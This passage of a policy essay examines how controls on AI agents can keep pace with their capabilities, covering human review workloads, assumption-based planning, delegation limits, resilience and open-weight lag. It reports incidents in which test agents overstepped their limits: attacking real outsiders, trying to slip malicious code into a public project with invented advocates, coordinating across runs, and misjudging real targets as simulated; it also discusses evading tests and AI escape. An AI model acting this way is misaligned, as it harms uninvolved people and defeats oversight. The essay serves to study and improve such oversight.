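Better agents take more actions, and those actions are harder to judge. The agents are also right more often, so reviewers come to trust them. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale. It also notes that people who use agents to write software may not know enough about software to review the result.

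Long tasks make agents harder to test. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of its Mythos Preview model, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use by staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main control. It recommends releasing agents in stages, monitoring them live and requiring their authorisation to be renewed.

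Logging extends to larger numbers of agents only if machines read most of the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it. One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, and software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person reading one of those 9.2 million a minute, eight hours a day, would have needed about 87 working years to review them all.

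### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent acted against real people or organisations unconnected to the test. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to argue for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

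AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, so they did not break out of anything. It had also switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the models' full capabilities. Both were common practice. The institute had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and said it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

Several other assumptions also failed. The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. It had treated the runs as separate, but one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. It was also relying on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of finding out,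 so earlier detection would have helped much more than a faster shutdown.

A test designer can't assume that an agent won't notice a test, or rely on it to tell tests from reality. Evaluators usually worry that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. But in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the challenge in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated too. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. AISI (2026) says in a follow-up post that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

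This was one challenge under unusual conditions, so it is poor evidence about how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In some runs a faulty prompt made it appear that no legitimate solution existed, but the agent also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed. The incident is more convincing as a lesson in design, because AISI knows more about dangerous models than almost anyone and still kept a setting it had chosen for weaker ones. Ordinary companies probably have many such settings.

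### Assumption-based planning

Around the end of the Cold War, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a method called assumption-based planning for the US Army, whose plans had rested on a Soviet threat that was disappearing. The planner finds the assumptions a plan can't do without, works out which could fail during the plan's lifetime, and chooses "signposts" that would show one failing. The planner also prepares ways to keep each assumption true and ways to cope if it fails. A company could adapt the method to its agents as follows.

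1. For each control, complete the sentence "This works only as long as ...". The answer has to be specific enough to turn out false. "Reviewers can cope" is too vague, whereas "reviewers spend at least 20 seconds on each request" is not.
2. Ask which of these assumptions could fail before the next review if progress is as fast as the planning range allows. Put the others aside, since a list of 80 assumptions will go unread.
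3. Choose a sign that would appear before serious harm does, and name the person who will look for it. As with any trigger, it has to leave enough time to bring in the replacement.
4. Name the replacement now, build as much of it as is affordable, and decide who can switch to it.
5. Go through the list again whenever the model, its tools or its permissions change.

Here is how three entries might look. The numbers are invented.

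| | Approval of every action | Internet access during tests | One set of credentials per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumption** | Reviewers read and understand each request | The agent goes online only to download tools | The agent works for one person and starts no other agents |
| **Sign that it is failing** | Reviewers miss more than one in five planted bad requests, or typically decide in under 20 seconds | The agent contacts any address that is not on an approved list | Staff cannot trace an action to a responsible person within an hour |
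| **Who looks for it, and when** | The security team, every week | Software, throughout each run | An auditor, on 50 random actions a month |
| **Replacement** | Approval for irreversible actions only, with automatic checks and fixed limits on the rest | A local store of tools and no outside connection | Short-lived credentials for each new agent, recording which agent started it |

The planted requests are there because the rate at which reviewers override an agent is hard to interpret. IMDA suggests tracking this rate, since a low one may mean that reviewers are approving everything without reading it. But a low rate may also mean that the agent is good, and the rate should fall as agents improve. A planted request has a known right answer, so a reviewer who approves it has made a mistake.

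The method's obvious weakness is that people can't write down an assumption they haven't noticed. AISI did not anticipate that agents would use their internet access against real people, and a form might not have changed that. Someone from outside the team will usually spot more, especially if their job is to imagine how the control could fail. Reading other organisations' incident reports also helps and takes less effort. But the method would have been useful to AISI even if its staff had foreseen nothing more, because the institute had already recognised and accepted the risk of internet access. A rule that such decisions lapse with each new model would have made somebody review that one.

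### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a company runs 100 agents and each takes 200 actions a day. A reviewer who decides on one action a minute for eight hours gets through 480. Reviewing everything would therefore take

100 × 200 / 480 ≈ 41.7

or 42 reviewers. If only 2% of the actions are irreversible and people review only those, there are 400 requests a day, and one reviewer is enough.

| | Review everything | Review only irreversible actions |
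|---|---|---|
| 20,000 actions a day | 42 reviewers | 1 reviewer |
| 200,000 actions a day | 417 reviewers | 9 reviewers |

The number of actions can grow tenfold without any agent becoming more capable, because the company might simply buy more of them.

The number of reviews under the second rule also grows with the number of actions, but it starts 50 times smaller, so a company willing to pay for 42 reviewers could keep using the rule until its agents took 50 times as many actions as today. Companies will probably give better agents more consequential work, though, and if the irreversible share rises from 2% to 10%, a tenfold increase in actions is enough to require all 42 reviewers. The same increase would also require 42 if the share stayed at 2% but each request took five minutes to understand. Anyone who adopts the rule should track the irreversible share and the review time as well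 as the number of requests.

Under the second rule, nobody checks the other 19,600 actions before they happen. Someone can undo each of them, but only after noticing the mistake. If one in a thousand is wrong, about 20 errors a day get through, rising to about 196 after tenfold growth. At that higher rate, if the company takes a week to find them, nearly 1,400 errors will have accumulated, and the agents will have built other work on top of them.

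The rule also relies on sorting the actions correctly. If the sorting mislabels 5% of the irreversible ones as reversible, 20 of them go ahead without review every day. Some are easy to mislabel. Reading a file changes nothing, but if the agent then includes the contents in a message, nobody can undo the disclosure. A series of steps can also be irreversible even if each step was reversible when the agent took it.

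These are real losses, but reviewing everything protects people less than it appears to. In the Anthropic test described at the start, reviewers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, 42 reviewers would miss more than eight in ten. One person deciding on 400 irreversible actions a day might do little better, so a careful company would hire two or three reviewers and give them time to think, which would still cost far less than reviewing everything and probably be safer.

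IMDA recommends something close to the second rule, with people approving high-stakes and irreversible actions, as well as unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice the normal length. In one of its case studies, Dayos, a Singapore software company, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer has to approve the fix. It doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes. People therefore approve or handle 40% of requests, which suggests that 2% may be optimistic for some kinds of work, although one request can involve many actions.

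### Duties that follow what an agent can do

A rule for "coding assistants" or "chatbots" will go out of date as products change. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria et al., 2026), a legal analysis, shows how this has already happened to internet law. The EU's Digital Services Act covers information that one user provides and another requests. It fits poorly when a platform's own AI helps to write a post and an endless feed delivers it to someone who didn't request it. Britain's regulator Ofcom could investigate whether the platform X had dealt with the risk of users seeing illegal AI-made images, but not how the standalone Grok service made them.

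Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 papers on governing agents and found no settled definition of "agent". If a duty applies to "agents", companies will argue that their product isn't one. They would find it harder to dispute a duty that applies to any system able to spend money without a person's approval.

Three properties make better conditions for a duty: what the system has permission to do, whether anyone can reverse it, and how long the system works before a person checks. For example, a company or regulator could require

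- logs for any system that can only read data
- a tested way to undo changes for any system that can alter records
- human approval or a fixed ceiling for any system that can spend money or contact outsiders
- live monitoring for any system that works more than eight hours between checks.

An agent that gains a new permission automatically takes on the matching duty, and nobody has to amend the rule.

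IMDA includes permissions and reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk, but not the length of time it works unsupervised. It does consider how closely people are involved and how many steps a task has, and in a case study of the open-source agent OpenClaw it advises against leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods. The length of unsupervised work should probably be a separate factor, because an agent that works all night can do far more damage between checks than one that stops for a check every ten minutes, even if both have identical permissions.

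Another Singaporean framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee present in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, goes further in this direction. Two of them developed it at GovTech, the government's technology agency. It attaches risks and controls to capabilities, meaning actions that a system can take on its own, such as running code, making payments or searching the web. They decided against regulating each tool separately because many tools do the same thing, one tool can do many things, and new tools appear so fast that the rules would soon be obsolete.

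In one worked example, an imaginary research assistant with three capabilities has 38 possible risks, ten of which matter enough to need controls. In another, an imaginary app builder with seven capabilities has 48, of which 25 need controls. The more powerful system gets more scrutiny, which is roughly what one would want. But some of the difference arises because the company behind the app builder is more cautious and sets a lower bar for which risks matter.

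That bar is the part of the method most likely to fail if progress is fast. A risk needs controls only if it scores high enough on both impact and likelihood. The research assistant's owner sets the minimum at three out of five for impact and four out of five for likelihood, so a risk that scored five for impact and three for likelihood would need no controls. Khoo and colleagues also suggest listing only risks that research or real cases support. This keeps the list short, but the first harm from a new capability may not be on it. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people before July 2026, so a list compiled this way before then might well have left out that risk. The method would extend better to more capable agents if the most severe risks stayed on the list however unlikely they seemed.

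Fixed technical limits extend to more capable agents better than instructions do. Reed and colleagues argue that a company can't rely on a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions and has to use technical means to restrict what the agent can decide. IMDA's framework gives the example of a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware blocks everything else. A more persuasive agent might sway a human approver, but it can't exceed this ceiling. It could still pay the wrong people within the ceiling, so the company also needs to check where the money went.

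### Stable interfaces and replaceable tests

Engineers make a system easy to update by keeping the connections between its parts the same when they replace the parts. A company can do this with its controls by sending every agent's request through one gate, which records who asked, what for, on whose authority and whether the action is reversible. A person might approve or reject requests this year and an automatic checker might do so next year, without any change to the agents or the records.

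IMDA suggests that the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, could serve as such a gate. A company could use it to filter out sensitive data, log every interaction and allow connections only to trusted services. The drug company MSD is building a similar layer and won't allow its agents the highest levels of autonomy until it works. But some agents operate a computer as a person does, by clicking and typing, and don't need the protocol, so the company has to put the limits on the accounts and networks they use.

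Tests need the same treatment because they become outdated, as METR's older tasks did. A rule can state what the company must show, such as that an agent stays within its permissions during a week of unsupervised work. The approved tests can go in a separate list that experts can change. Khoo and colleagues use this kind of separation in their method, which has a fixed structure but has the company update its list of risks and controls on a regular schedule.

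Permissions should expire too, and the safest default is for standing approvals to lapse when the model changes. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's examples, an approval to edit files lasts for one session, but an approval to run a command can be permanent for a project, although the software asks again if a later command looks suspicious. A permanent approval saves time, but whoever gave it was judging one model, and its successor may be able to do much more with the same command. IMDA's May update moves towards the safer default by recommending that companies decide in advance which changes require a new review, such as a new model, a modified tool or a new business use.

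### Agents that direct other agents

Most identity systems are designed for one person per account. IMDA acknowledges that these systems work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions, or starts other agents that start more. Until better systems exist, it recommends giving each agent a unique identity and permissions that expire and that the agent can't pass on. People should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. Khoo and colleagues treat delegating work to other agents as a separate capability, so a system that gains it also gains the associated risks and controls.

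This is good advice, but IMDA lets a company tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent instead of to a person. After a few rounds of delegation, it may be hard to find the person responsible. Each agent's record should therefore name the person at the top of the chain as well as the agent directly above it.

Limits also have to cover an agent and all the agents it starts as a group. If each agent may spend $1,000 without approval, one that can start 50 others can in effect spend more than $50,000. The $1,000 limit should apply to the group's total spending. Similarly, if an agent has to stop for a check after eight hours and hands the job to a new agent after seven, the new agent should have to stop after one. A shutdown command has to reach every agent in the group, or the others will keep working after the first one stops.

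Even this wouldn't cover agents that have no common supervisor. The agents in AISI's test ran separately and found each other's work on a public website. Monitoring software that examines one agent at a time would probably miss that kind of cooperation.

For regulators, the difficulty extends to the companies that supply AI to the firms they regulate. Reed and colleagues identify three assumptions in current regulation that autonomous AI undermines: that a firm can understand and guard against the risks of the technology it buys, that people make the decisions, and that the firm can explain afterwards what went wrong. A bank using an agent may not know about a weakness that the model's developer has found, and the developer may not know how the bank uses the model. They suggest that regulators extend their oversight to suppliers, either through the contracts that regulated firms sign or by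 regulating the most important suppliers directly, as Britain can already do in finance.

Another proposal is to judge an agent by whether it does at least as well as a person would in the same situation. This standard extends well to more capable agents for a while, because courts and professions already know what competent work looks like. It gets harder to apply when agents do work that no person could do. It also covers only one decision at a time, so it does not account for the risk of thousands of copies of an agent making the same mistake at once, which human employees rarely do.

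Reed and colleagues want regulators to supervise agents while they run, mostly through automation, with access to logs and possibly the authority to suspend a system. They also point out that firms create evidence against themselves by monitoring their agents closely, and can plead ignorance if they barely monitor them. Firms may therefore monitor too little if the choice is left to them, which makes a duty to monitor more important.

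| | IMDA | Khoo and colleagues | Reed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What duties depend on** | Access, reversibility, autonomy and similar factors | What the system can do on its own | The regulated activity, with technical limits on the agent |
| **How the rules keep up** | New versions, plus reviews when a company changes its agents | Regular updates to a list of risks and controls | Continuous exchange of information between firms and regulators |
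| **Agents that use other agents** | Unique identities and limited permissions, with gaps acknowledged | Delegation counts as a capability | No specific rule, but suppliers share responsibility |
| **Status** | Guidance for companies | A method that organisations can adopt | Proposals for regulators |

Singapore has shown that guidance can change quickly. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) announced the first version of the framework on 22 January. IMDA published the second on 20 May, drawing on comments from more than 60 companies and adding material on groups of agents and inattentive reviewers. The update took four months, about half the time the EU needed for its Digital Omnibus. But like the EU's code of practice, the framework is easy to change partly because companies don't have to follow it. Raji and Bashir knew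 of no other formal framework devoted to agents.

### What extensibility costs if agents stop improving

Some controls that extend to more capable agents are also useful immediately. Reviewing only irreversible actions takes one person instead of 42, even if agents never improve. Permissions and logs are also useful at any speed of progress, since agents already delete things they shouldn't.

Other controls require little work if AI progress stalls, because they call for action only when something changes. A company that reviews its assumptions with each new model has nothing to review if no new models appear, whereas an annual review would continue regardless. Similarly, if duties depend on what agents are permitted to do, a company whose agents can only read files never has to do more than keep logs.

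The expensive controls are the ones a company or regulator must build before knowing whether it will need them. Suppose a gate for all agent requests costs 50 to build now and would cost 200 to add later in a hurry. Ignoring any harm in the meantime, it is worth building now if the chance of needing it is above 25%. The live supervision system for regulators that Reed and colleagues describe would need a much stronger case, since it requires scarce experts and would have little to supervise if firms used only simple agents.

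A company can often build just the part of a control that would be hard to add later. If its agents never start other agents, it doesn't need an elaborate identity system, but it can add an empty "started by" field to its logs. Adding the field takes almost no work, and reconstructing the information afterwards might be impossible.

Temporary controls can also become permanent. Stability Solutions, a data company in IMDA's case studies, has employees read every outside message before its public-facing agent sees it, and expects to end this review once the agent is safer and more reliable. If the agent doesn't improve, the company will have to keep paying those employees or accept a risk it has so far refused. The company would benefit from deciding now how long it is willing to wait.

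A stall also leaves more time to notice that a control is too strict. GovTech introduced coding agents in October 2025 for its own staff only, on less sensitive systems and without connections to outside tools. As it prepared to include other agencies, it simplified its rules for connecting tools and let agents run some commands in a protected area without asking each time. Dayos plans to reconsider which tasks it keeps from its agent as safeguards improve. Each entry in a table of assumptions could therefore also list a sign that would justify loosening the control.

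### Controls that will not extend

A company that doesn't know how many agents it is running, or who is responsible for each, can't extend its controls to more agents. Uncontrolled growth in the number of agents is already common enough for IMDA to list it as a risk. An inspector could ask the company for a list of its agents and the people responsible for them, then trace a few of the agents on it.

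The dates on approvals also show whether the company has reviewed an agent's permissions since the model changed. If it granted them two models ago and hasn't looked at them since, it is in the same position as AISI before July. So is a company whose risk assessment describes what the agent is for but not what it can access.

A company may say that it will switch from human reviewers to automatic checks when the reviewers can't keep up, but not have built the checks. It can find out whether it has a working replacement by running it for a day while the reviewers are still there to catch anything the checks miss. The trial would also show whether the company knows which of its agents' actions are irreversible, because the checks need that information to send the right requests to a person.

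## Limiting the damage when progress outruns the controls

However often a company reviews its controls, it will sometimes discover too late that its agents have outgrown one. Governments and companies therefore also need resilient protections, which don't depend on correct forecasts and still limit harm after one of their assumptions or parts has failed.

| Part of resilience | What it does | How it tends to fail |
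|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | Gives several safeguards a chance to stop the same harm | They all have the same flaw |
| Early detection | Finds the harm while it is small | Staff look only for harms they have seen before |
| Rehearsed response | Contains the harm quickly | The plan relies on someone who is away |
| Limited emergency powers | Lets officials act before a legislature could | Temporary powers become permanent |
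| Recovery | Restores services and data | Nobody has ever tried restoring the backups |
| Stronger defences in society | Makes hospitals, power grids and laboratories harder to attack | It takes years, and no single body is responsible |

### Why layers have to fail independently

Aviation regulators rely on several safeguards. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves new aeroplanes, and as Lawfare points out, further rules cover who can fly them, how airlines maintain them and where they can land. Xavier recommends a similar combination for AI in government: limits on the model, access rules, logs, deliberate attempts to break the system and monitoring after release.

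If three layers of defense each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, just as with a single layer.

Most real safeguards are somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that an attack uses a flaw all three layers share, and q the chance that a layer misses any other attack. If c is 1%, q has to be about 9.1% for each layer to miss 10% overall. The chance that all three miss is then

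c + (1 − c)q³ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 1.07%

The shared flaw causes only a tenth of each layer's misses, but more than ten times as many attacks get through all three layers as would if the layers failed independently. Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw would only reduce the share of attacks that get through to 1.01%, whereas removing the flaw from one of the original three would reduce it to about 0.17%. Shared flaws are more dangerous with real attackers than in this calculation, because someone who finds one will use it every time.

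A wrong forecast can also weaken several safeguards at once. If a company's permissions, monitoring and response plan all assume that agents can't work unsupervised for more than a day, all three may fail in the same month if agents turn out to be able to. At least one safeguard should work however capable the agent is, as a fixed spending limit does.

### Noticing in time

In July 2026, OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). AISI took three days to notice its own incident that month.

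Some harms, such as self-copying malware, grow while they go undetected. If one doubles every 12 hours, it will be 64 times its original size after three days, but only four times after one. Responding an hour sooner would make it only about 6% smaller.

Once people have noticed a problem, rehearsal matters more. A useful drill includes the awkward parts, such as trying on a Sunday to reach the person who can approve a shutdown, and rebuilding a system from its backups.

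### The case for putting resilience before restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for relying on resilience. They expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, but they base their policy argument on the fact that experts disagree about this and probably always will.

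Narayanan and Kapoor argue that compromise between the two camps is difficult because protecting against one danger can make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it also concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They also distrust probability estimates of AI catastrophe because they think these estimates are based on neither past cases nor a reliable model. They therefore prefer policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove wrong.

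They sort resilience measures into four groups and call the first three "no regret":

1. protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
2. building the capacity to respond, for example through research, transparency and expertise in government
3. direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and help for software developers who want to use AI defensively
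4. spreading power, by encouraging competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They concede that the fourth group could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. It argues that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, training is getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licences. A country that relies on restriction has few other defences if somebody steals a model. If most products use the same few models, they will also share the same weaknesses, as Windows computers did when worms spread through them in the 2000s.

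Narayanan and Kapoor updated the argument in May 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its unforeseen dangers justify restricting what companies release. Nuclear controls worked, to the extent they did, because bombs need enriched uranium. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such bottleneck in AI, so they think restrictions can provide only months of delay. To keep the restrictions working, governments would have to restrict open models, then access to companies' own models, and might eventually restrict the movement of researchers.

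Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is encryption. The US government once limited its export and wanted access to private messages, but later rolled back the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Computer security likewise improved through better software and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting who could own a computer. They admit that the transition was painful and that, for a time, 15-year-olds could take down leading websites.

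They also explain that governments have done so little to build resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of local organisations to work together, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order. This diagnosis is fair, but it is a problem for their own proposal. If governments are too disorganised to build resilience, they may not have it when a restriction fails or when they have decided against restricting anything.

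### Harms that are too fast or too large

Resilience only works if society survives the first harm and has time to learn from it. Critics doubt this will always be true of AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The Government Office for Science thinks AI could cause serious, potentially existential, harm unless governments intervene.

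The publicly known incidents of 2026 have mostly been recoverable, which is encouraging but weak evidence that future ones will be. Even if people had recovered from all of 20 serious incidents, the true share of unrecoverable ones could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Future systems will also be more capable than the ones that caused these incidents.

The evidence from cybersecurity is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first. But defenders also have to write a fix and get people to install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a freely downloadable model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

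An attacker making a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI. This is probably the strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But if those defences failed, a new disease could spread worldwide before anyone had a vaccine, causing deaths that no later recovery could undo.

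The hardest case is an AI that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, since further research might show that it is zero. They expect an unreliable system to fail in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. AISI's incident partly supports them, because people discovered the bad behaviour during a test. But it also shows that a test can put outsiders at risk. In addition, a system that can recognise tests might not fail early.

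It seems reasonable to put resilience first where people can recover from the harm and attackers will soon have the capability anyway. Most cyberattacks and fraud meet both conditions. Where a single failure could kill millions, option value favours adding restrictions, even if they gain only a few months. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a mild version of this argument, since they think testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

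### Emergency powers with limits

Some emergencies would require a government to order a model offline. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an intervention more extraordinary, and harder to justify, if it

- responds to harm that nobody has yet demonstrated
- burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses normal lawmaking.

An order to suspend a dangerous model would usually meet the first two conditions. A legislature can avoid the third by granting the power in advance, and can limit the damage from the others by keeping the power narrow. For example, the law might let a named official suspend one model on stated grounds, with published reasons. The order would lapse after 14 days unless a court renewed it. Limits like these also answer Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that supporters of such powers specify where they would stop.

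### The adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. The usual way to estimate it is to measure how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the overall gap had averaged four months since January. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put the gap at about three months.

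The estimated gap is longer for cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's October estimate was six to seven months, but the two groups used different tests, so the later estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

After the buffer ends, the developer can no longer enforce safeguards. GLM-5.2, an earlier open model, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The usable buffer is also shorter than the measured one, because defenders can't start until somebody tells them what the new model can do.

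Whether six months is enough depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. If an organisation fixes half of its remaining flaws every h months, the share left after a buffer of B months is 2^(−B/h).

| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Left after 3 months | Left after 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 1% |
| 2 months | 35% | 11% |
| 6 months | 71% | 47% |

These repair speeds are invented, but a large software company might resemble the first row, and a hospital with old equipment might resemble the last. The hospital would gain more from speeding up its repairs to the two-month rate than from a doubled buffer.

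The pace of progress also affects how much a buffer helps defenders. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about 3.5-fold during a 6.5-month buffer, compared with 1.9-fold if it doubles every seven months. Faster growth leaves defenders with more new attacks to prepare for. If progress stalls, open models will eventually catch up and the buffer will disappear. Defenders would then have a backlog to clear but would face fewer unexpected attacks.

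### Restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to use the buffer deliberately in April 2026. Its unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic (2026) gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software first, instead of selling access to everyone. The launch partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

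By 22 May, about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking them, reporting them and writing fixes.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, complained that Anthropic withheld the details, and pointed out that almost none of the flaws had been patched. His last point is serious because finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it, although two months is a short time to patch so much important software.

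Restrictions on access can also fail. The newsletter *AI #165* reported that unauthorised users from an online forum had gained access to Mythos. In June, Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that freely available models were making the restriction pointless.

That is a good objection if the restriction was meant to keep the capability from attackers permanently. The restriction may have been more useful as a head start. A lag of six to seven months would put open models at Mythos Preview's level by October or November. The Firefox result, published on 29 October, fits this timing, although it doesn't show that GLM 5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview.

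A bigger weakness was that the launch partners, who got the head start, were mostly large technology companies, which can usually patch quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are still poorly defended. These organisations have the most to gain from extra time, if someone also helps them use it.

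In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Days later, OpenAI adopted a similar staged release. It announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest hacking abilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

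### What haste costs

Installing fixes quickly can break the systems they are supposed to protect. On 17 November 2026, a classified communications network at the US National Security Agency went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to urgent patching after AI helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. He said some systems did "not come back up" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

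The evidence that botched patches caused other outages that month is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked the banking outages to botched patches, according to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, but JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, and the government saw no sign that the failures were connected or that hackers were responsible.

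Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on fixing flaws that Mythos had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. He defends the disruption by comparing it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs rather than letting it collapse.

The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how much testing to skip. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that does 50 units of damage, and testing would remove 80% of that risk. Testing then reduces expected damage by 0.02 × 50 × 0.8 = 0.8 units. If each day without the patch brings a 0.1% chance of an attack that does 200 units of damage, each day of testing adds 0.2 units of expected damage, so the company should test for up to four days. If attackers use AI to turn the published fix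 into an attack and the daily chance rises to 0.4%, the company should test for no more than one day.

AI-assisted attackers justify testing patches less before installing them, but some testing is still needed. A company can also install a patch on a few machines first and keep the old version ready to restore. Banks that all install the same patch on the same night would all share any flaw in it, however carefully each one prepared.

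### A defence prepared for another threat

Much of the encryption now in use depends on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, but cryptographers spent years preparing replacements, and the US standards agency NIST published post-quantum standards for them.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. Cryptographers had prepared the post-quantum standards for a different uncertain threat, quantum computers, but the standards also help here because they rely on different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses.

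The replacement protects only people who have installed it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching several years from now, and are now rushing to finish in the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), issued three days before the disclosure, eight companies backed the government's call for everyone to move faster. Switching cannot protect messages that a spy has already copied and manages to decrypt.

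In July, researchers using Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers (Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026)). Fortunately, HAWK wasn't protecting any real systems, but the attack showed that AI can find weaknesses in the new designs too. HAWK and most of the new standards use the mathematics of lattices, so one breakthrough might damage several of them, although they rely on different lattice problems.

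The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), called this an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the move to new ones was already under way. His exception was if AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers depend on. Unless that happens, organisations can protect themselves by making their encryption easy to replace, or by combining two methods so that an attacker has to break both.

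### Resilience spending if AI stalls

A defence that also works against ordinary trouble needs much less help from the forecast. Suppose a hospital's tested backups cost 10 and prevent 8 of losses from ordinary crime and equipment failure. Under fast AI progress, they would prevent another 40. If p is the probability of fast progress, they are worth buying when

8 + 40p > 10

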